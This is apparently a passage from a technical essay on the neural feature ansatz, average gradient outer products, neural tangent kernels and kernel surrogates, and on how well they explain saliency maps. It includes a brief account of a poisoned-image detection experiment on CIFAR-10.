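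They then measured both versions of the correlation in fully connected networks on six image datasets, in VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, and in the query, key and value layers of a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare. All the networks started with large random weights. The correlation was consistently higher for the weight changes than for the full weights, especially early in training and in deeper layers. In most settings the two correlations converged late in training, when the changes had become larger than the initial weights. An update rule that normalises the gradient of each layer raised the correlations further.

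The ansatz also helps identify networks outside the kernel regime. If the first hidden layer is much wider than the input, $W_0^\top W_0$ is close to a multiple of the identity at initialization, and in the kernel regime it stays so during training. A network whose first-layer weights are much larger on five features than on the others has therefore left that regime.

### From average saliency to a single map

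If the ansatz holds with exponent 1, the squared length of the weights leaving a feature is proportional to the feature's mean squared saliency. We could then rank the features by mean squared saliency using only the weights.

We can infer much less from this about a single saliency map. In the five-feature task, the slope of the target with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1+x_3$. Its mean square is 2, the same as for the other four relevant features. But at an input that begins $(3,1,-3,1,2)$, the gradient for those five features is $(3,0,2,-1,4)$, so $x_2$ has zero saliency there. The average gradient is zero for every feature, because positive and negative slopes are equally common.

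Very different collections of maps can have the same AGOP. Reversing the sign of one map leaves its outer product unchanged. Swapping the maps of a dog photograph and a cat photograph leaves the average unchanged, although both images then have the wrong explanation.

In a convolutional network, the AGOP also averages over all positions in the image, so it loses information about location. The first layer of VGG-11 applies filters to 3 × 3 pixel patches with three colour channels, so its AGOP is a 27 × 27 matrix. This matrix can show that the network is sensitive to a certain kind of edge, but not where that edge is in a photograph.

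### Linear networks and the exponent

In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Tansley, Massart and Cartis prove the ansatz for networks without activation functions. Call two neighbouring layers balanced if $W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}=W_lW_l^\top$. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves this property in a linear network. With two layers, the AGOP is then

$$W_0^\top W_1^\top W_1W_0=W_0^\top W_0W_0^\top W_0=(W_0^\top W_0)^2,$$

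so $W_0^\top W_0$ is the square root of the AGOP throughout training. Here $K=W_1^\top W_1$ equals $W_0W_0^\top$, which is perfect alignment between the weights and the signals. Repeating the argument for $L+1$ weight matrices gives

$$W_0^\top W_0=\mathrm{AGOP}^{1/(L+1)} .$$

If the layers start out unbalanced, weight decay makes the difference between the two sides shrink exponentially with training time.

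The exponent makes high correlations easier to reach. Raising a matrix to a small power pulls its non-zero eigenvalues closer together, so both sides can look alike even before training. In an experiment with five linear layers, Tansley and colleagues report a correlation of 0.915 before training and 1.000 after.

The result provides little information about saliency when the network has a single output. A linear network then has the same saliency map at every input, so its AGOP is the outer product of one vector with itself, and every power of the AGOP is proportional to the AGOP. The exponent matters only when the network has several outputs or is nonlinear, and the theorem doesn't apply to nonlinear networks.

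Tansley and colleagues also give a ReLU network that violates the ansatz. It computes

$$f(x)=\max(x_1,0)+\max(x_2,0)$$

with one hidden unit per feature, so $W_0^\top W_0$ is the identity. For inputs spread equally over the four quadrants, the AGOP is

$$\frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

and no positive power of this matrix is a multiple of the identity. The off-diagonal entries come from the quarter of inputs at which both gates are open. A linear network has no gates, which is why the proof works there and fails here.

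The counterexample refutes exact proportionality, but the correlation between $W_0^\top W_0$ and the AGOP is still 0.89. The counterexample also depends on the network being narrow. Tansley and colleagues note that a wider network can represent the same function and satisfy the ansatz. For example, adding a third hidden unit with incoming weights $(1,1)$ and an output weight of zero leaves the function and all its saliency maps unchanged, but makes $W_0^\top W_0$ four times the AGOP. Whether the ansatz holds therefore depends partly on weights that have no effect on any explanation, although weight decay would remove such a unit.

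### What holds exactly at convergence

The Features at Convergence Theorem of Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaces the ansatz with an equation that needs no exponent. At a stationary point with weight decay, $W_0$ is a sum over training examples with coefficients $\beta_i$. Multiplying that sum by $W_0^\top$ gives the theorem for the first layer, in the notation used earlier:

$$W_0^\top W_0=\sum_i\beta_i\,\nabla_xf(x^{(i)})\,x^{(i)\top}.$$

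The diagonal entries are of particular interest here:

$$\|w_j\|^2=\sum_i\beta_i\;x^{(i)}_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x^{(i)}).$$

At convergence, the squared length of the weights leaving a feature equals a weighted sum of that feature's gradient times input over the training set. In the earlier one-unit network with two training examples, gradient times input for feature $a$ is 6 and 3, and the coefficients are $2/3$ and $-1/3$. The sum is $4-1=3$, which is the square of the feature's weight, $\sqrt3$. This relation is exact, whereas the ansatz relates the first-layer weights to squared saliency approximately.

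Boix-Adsera and colleagues compared the theorem's matrix with the AGOP on fully connected ReLU networks with five hidden layers, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a weight decay of 0.0001. By the end of training, the theorem's matrix generally correlated better with the weights. This is only partly a test of which matrix is better, because the theorem must hold at a stationary point, so its correlation measures how close training came to one. That correlation was low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end.

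To further distinguish the AGOP from the theorem's matrix, they designed a dataset with the target $0.02\,x_1x_2+x_3x_4$. Almost every input is $(1,1,0,0)$, but in one input in 100,000, each feature is drawn at random from 0, 1 and 2. At the common input, the target's gradient is $(0.02,0.02,0,0)$, so the AGOP is concentrated on the first two features. But the weights are concentrated on the last two, because the network needs much larger weights to compute $x_3x_4$ than $0.02\,x_1x_2$. In a trained network with squared activations, the weights had a correlation of 0.994 with the theorem's matrix and less than 0.068 with the AGOP.

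In this example, average saliency correctly measures what the output is sensitive to on typical inputs, and the weights show what the network can compute on rare ones. Using average saliency to choose which features to remove would delete the two that matter most when they are present.

On ordinary data the two matrices usually agree. Boix-Adsera and colleagues tried both in recursive feature machines, which fit a kernel regression, rescale the input features using the saliency of the fitted predictor, and repeat. Across 120 small tabular datasets, accuracy averaged 83.7% with a fixed Laplace kernel, 85.1% with updates based on the AGOP and 85.2% with updates based on the theorem. Rescaling features by saliency averaged over the data therefore improves the kernel modestly.

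### Alignment with the labels, layer by layer

The ansatz is about weights. A different measurement asks which layer terms of the NTK match the labels. Write $\Theta_l$ for the matrix of layer terms between all pairs of training inputs and $y$ for the list of labels. Lou and colleagues use the correlation

$$A_l=\rho\bigl(C\,\Theta_l\,C,\;C\,yy^\top C\bigr),$$

where $C$ subtracts averages. The matrix $yy^\top$ is positive for pairs with the same label and negative for pairs with opposite labels $\pm1$. A high $A_l$ means that a gradient step on layer $l$ alone moves the outputs of similarly labelled examples together, in the direction of their labels.

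During training the alignment rose most in some hidden layer, and it tended to be lowest in the first and last layers. Lou and colleagues explain the peak by what happens to the two factors of a layer term in a very wide random network. The similarity of the activations approaches a constant as the signal moves up through the layers, and by layer $l$ the remaining information about the inputs has shrunk like $1/l^2$. The similarity of the backpropagated signals loses information on the way down, like $(l/L)^3$, which is the same cubic decay that makes saliency maps in deep random networks unrelated. They conjecture that alignment is highest where the two losses balance:

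$$\frac1{l^2}=\frac{l^3}{L^3}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad l=L^{3/5}.$$

The predicted peak is near layer 6 in a 20-layer network and near layer 16 in a 100-layer network, up to an unknown constant. In fully connected networks with 256 units per layer, trained on three image datasets, the peak's position grew with depth at close to the predicted rate. But the constant depends on the learning rate, and other architectures behave differently. The peak was in the middle layers of VGG19 and close to the last layer of ResNet18.

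This matters for explanations because only the first-layer term splits by input feature, and that term tends to be among the least aligned with the labels. The last-layer term, which representer points use, also tends to be poorly aligned. A hidden layer's term would group training examples more closely by label, but it doesn't split by input feature.

Low alignment means that training the first layer further would do little to separate the classes. It doesn't imply that saliency maps miss what the network has learned, because the signal $\delta_0$ passes through every later layer before it reaches the input, so a saliency map depends on all the weights. At a stationary point with weight decay, the first-layer term with the right coefficients still reproduces the network's output exactly.

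Nor does high alignment prove that a network computes something its initial kernel could not. LeJeune and Alemohammad (2023), in *An Adaptive Tangent Feature Perspective of Neural Networks*, study a simplified model in which training may transform the weight gradients while it fits the data. If the transformation is unrestricted, the kernel for a single output becomes

$$K(x,z)=K_0(x,z)+c\,\bigl(f(x)-f_0(x)\bigr)\bigl(f(z)-f_0(z)\bigr),$$

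where $K_0$ is the initial kernel, $f_0$ the initial network and $c$ a non-negative constant. The added term aligns the kernel with the labels, and this alignment is pronounced only when the initial kernel fits the task poorly. The predictions, however, are exactly those of regression with the unchanged kernel $K_0$. The saliency maps must then be the same as well, because they are gradients of the same function. Only when LeJeune and Alemohammad restrict the transformation, for example to separate blocks of weights, do the predictions change.

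### The trained network's kernel as a surrogate

A surrogate is a simpler model that people can study in place of the network it imitates. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* builds one from the NTK of the trained network. It adds up the kernels of all the classes and divides by the lengths of the gradients, so that every input has similarity 1 with itself. It then fits a linear classifier to these similarities on the network's training data. Each training example contributes one term to every class score.

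To measure faithfulness, the study ranks the test inputs by the probability of the correct class, once according to the network and once according to the surrogate. Kendall's $\tau$, which compares the rankings, is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, $\tau$ lay between 0.70 and 0.88. Ignoring ties, the two models therefore ordered between 85% and 94% of input pairs the same way. The surrogate's accuracy was within 2.2 percentage points of the network's in every case.

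These surrogates use the kernel at the end of training, which reflects what the network has learned. They could succeed even if the kernel changed completely during training, so their success isn't evidence for the kernel regime.

The study also compared several kernels on ResNet18, trained on CIFAR-10, and on BERT, a language model adapted to judge whether sentences are grammatical:

| Kernel | $\tau$, ResNet18 | $\tau$, BERT |
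|---|---|---|
| NTK, normalised | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| NTK, normalised, compressed by random projection | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| NTK, not normalised | 0.66 | 0.5 |
| Activations of several layers | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Activations of the last hidden layer | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last two kernels contain no backpropagated signals. On ResNet18, the activations of several layers did almost as well as the full NTK, so the backpropagated signals, which the NTK shares with saliency, contributed very little to the match. They seem to have mattered more on BERT. Computing the full kernel for ResNet18 took 389 hours, compared with about one hour with random projection.

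In a further experiment, the researchers poisoned a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images by adding a yellow square and giving them all the same wrong label, so that the square triggered that label at test time. The surrogate was less faithful here, with a $\tau$ of 0.64 on clean images and 0.57 on poisoned ones. But the kernel was very good at tracing the wrong label to the poisoned training images. The researchers flagged a test image when at least three of the five training images most similar to it under the kernel were poisoned, and this caught all the poisoned test images with almost no false alarms. With the last hidden layer's activations, the same rule caught half of them, and fewer than 2% of the images it flagged were poisoned.

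The influence on a prediction was also spread over many training examples in every case examined. The study concludes that showing only the few most influential images can mislead. Showing only the largest few rows of a saliency map split by training example could mislead in the same way, because those rows may account for little of the total.

### Do very wide networks follow their initial kernel?

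In the kernel regime, a trained network should match regression with its kernel at initialization. Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, tested this on simulated data with 15 input features and 1,000 observations, a third of them held out for testing. They drew the targets from a Gaussian process (a distribution over functions) whose covariance was the NTK of a network with one hidden layer. They then trained ReLU networks with 10,000 units per hidden layer by stochastic gradient descent at a small learning rate. The table gives the average root mean squared error over 50 trials.

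| Predictor | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| Regression with the NTK | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Regression with the NTK, no biases | 0.081 | 0.084 |
| Regression with the kernel of an untrained network | 0.063 | 0.064 |

A Laplace kernel with arbitrarily chosen settings had an error of 0.104. The networks had about three times the error of the kernels they were supposed to be equivalent to. Adding a second hidden layer helped the networks but not the kernels. Liu and colleagues conclude that the equivalence doesn't hold well in practice.

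Part of the gap is due to the data, which came from the NTK itself, so regression with that kernel is close to the best possible predictor. Still, the theory predicts that the networks would do equally well on these data, and they did not. One possible reason is that they did not train for long enough. Kernel regression is the end point of infinitely long training, and gradient descent learns some patterns in the data very slowly. The networks trained for 3,000 or 6,000 epochs, and test errors alone can't show how close they came to that end point. Comparing the two predictors input by input, at several stages of training, would be a more direct test.

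Another of their arguments is weaker. The kernel of an untrained network performs as well as the NTK. They say this should be impossible because an untrained network has learned nothing, but regression with that kernel still learns from the labels. It corresponds to training only the output layer on top of random hidden units, which can work very well on smooth targets. The small effect of depth on the kernels isn't surprising either, because Bietti and Bach showed that deep and shallow ReLU kernels have the same function space.

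St-Arnaud and colleagues take a more favourable view of the kernel. They argue that the usual contrast between lazy training and feature learning is too simple, because the tiny changes in a wide layer's activations add up. This combined change is compatible with a constant kernel. In a layer of $m$ units, each activation changes by about $1/\sqrt m$, so the vector of changes has a length of about 1. The activation vector has a length of about $\sqrt m$, so the relative change vanishes as the layer grows.

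Evidence suggests that how finite networks compare with the NTK depends on their architecture and shape. Kernel regression with the NTK often outperforms finite fully connected networks, but ordinary convolutional networks usually outperform it. If a network is deep relative to its width, its initial kernel varies so much between random initializations that the infinite-width formula is a poor guide to any single network.

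### Comparing the saliency maps

Both the surrogate study and the test by Liu and colleagues compare outputs, which can agree even when the saliency maps don't. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have brightnesses $x_1$ and $x_2$ that are equal in every image, and a network computes $x_1$ while its surrogate computes $x_2$. The outputs are identical on all the data and $\tau$ is 1, but the saliency maps are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Integrated gradients from a black baseline also differ, attributing the whole output to the first pixel for the network and to the second for the surrogate.

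In earlier work cited by Beaglehole and colleagues, the first-layer matrix $W_0^\top W_0$ of a well-trained network correlated highly with the AGOP of a fixed kernel method trained on the same data. This is the closest measurement to a direct comparison. A kernel predictor's saliency, averaged over the data, can therefore resemble the structure of a network's learned first-layer weights. The comparison is only of averages, and the kernel was not fitted to imitate the network.

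Comparing individual maps would take care, because the NTK of a finite ReLU network is discontinuous in its inputs. In the three-unit network, let $z=(2,1)$ and move $x$ across the line $a=b$ at $(1,1)$. The third gate switches, and the PTK between $x$ and $z$ drops from 6 to 2 and the NTK from 21 to 9, although the network's output changes smoothly through zero. A surrogate built from such kernels generally jumps wherever a gate switches. Its gradient doesn't capture these jumps, so integrated gradients doesn't satisfy completeness for the surrogate. At an exact stationary point with weight decay, the jumps cancel because the weighted sum of kernels is the network itself, but they may not cancel if the surrogate's coefficients are fitted separately.

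Making the network wider shrinks the individual jumps but does not remove their total effect. In the infinite-width example with the single training input $(0.6,0.8)$, the saliency map at $(1,0)$ was $(0.55,0.66)$, of which switching gates contributed $(0,0.10)$. Backpropagating through the kernel of a very wide finite network would omit this contribution and give about $(0.55,0.56)$. Measuring how the surrogate's output changes over small but finite steps would include it.

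The poisoned images would suit such a test well because the wrong label has a known cause, the yellow square, at a definite place in the image. If the surrogate and the network produce that label for the same reason, removing the square should change both outputs, and both attributions should fall on the square.
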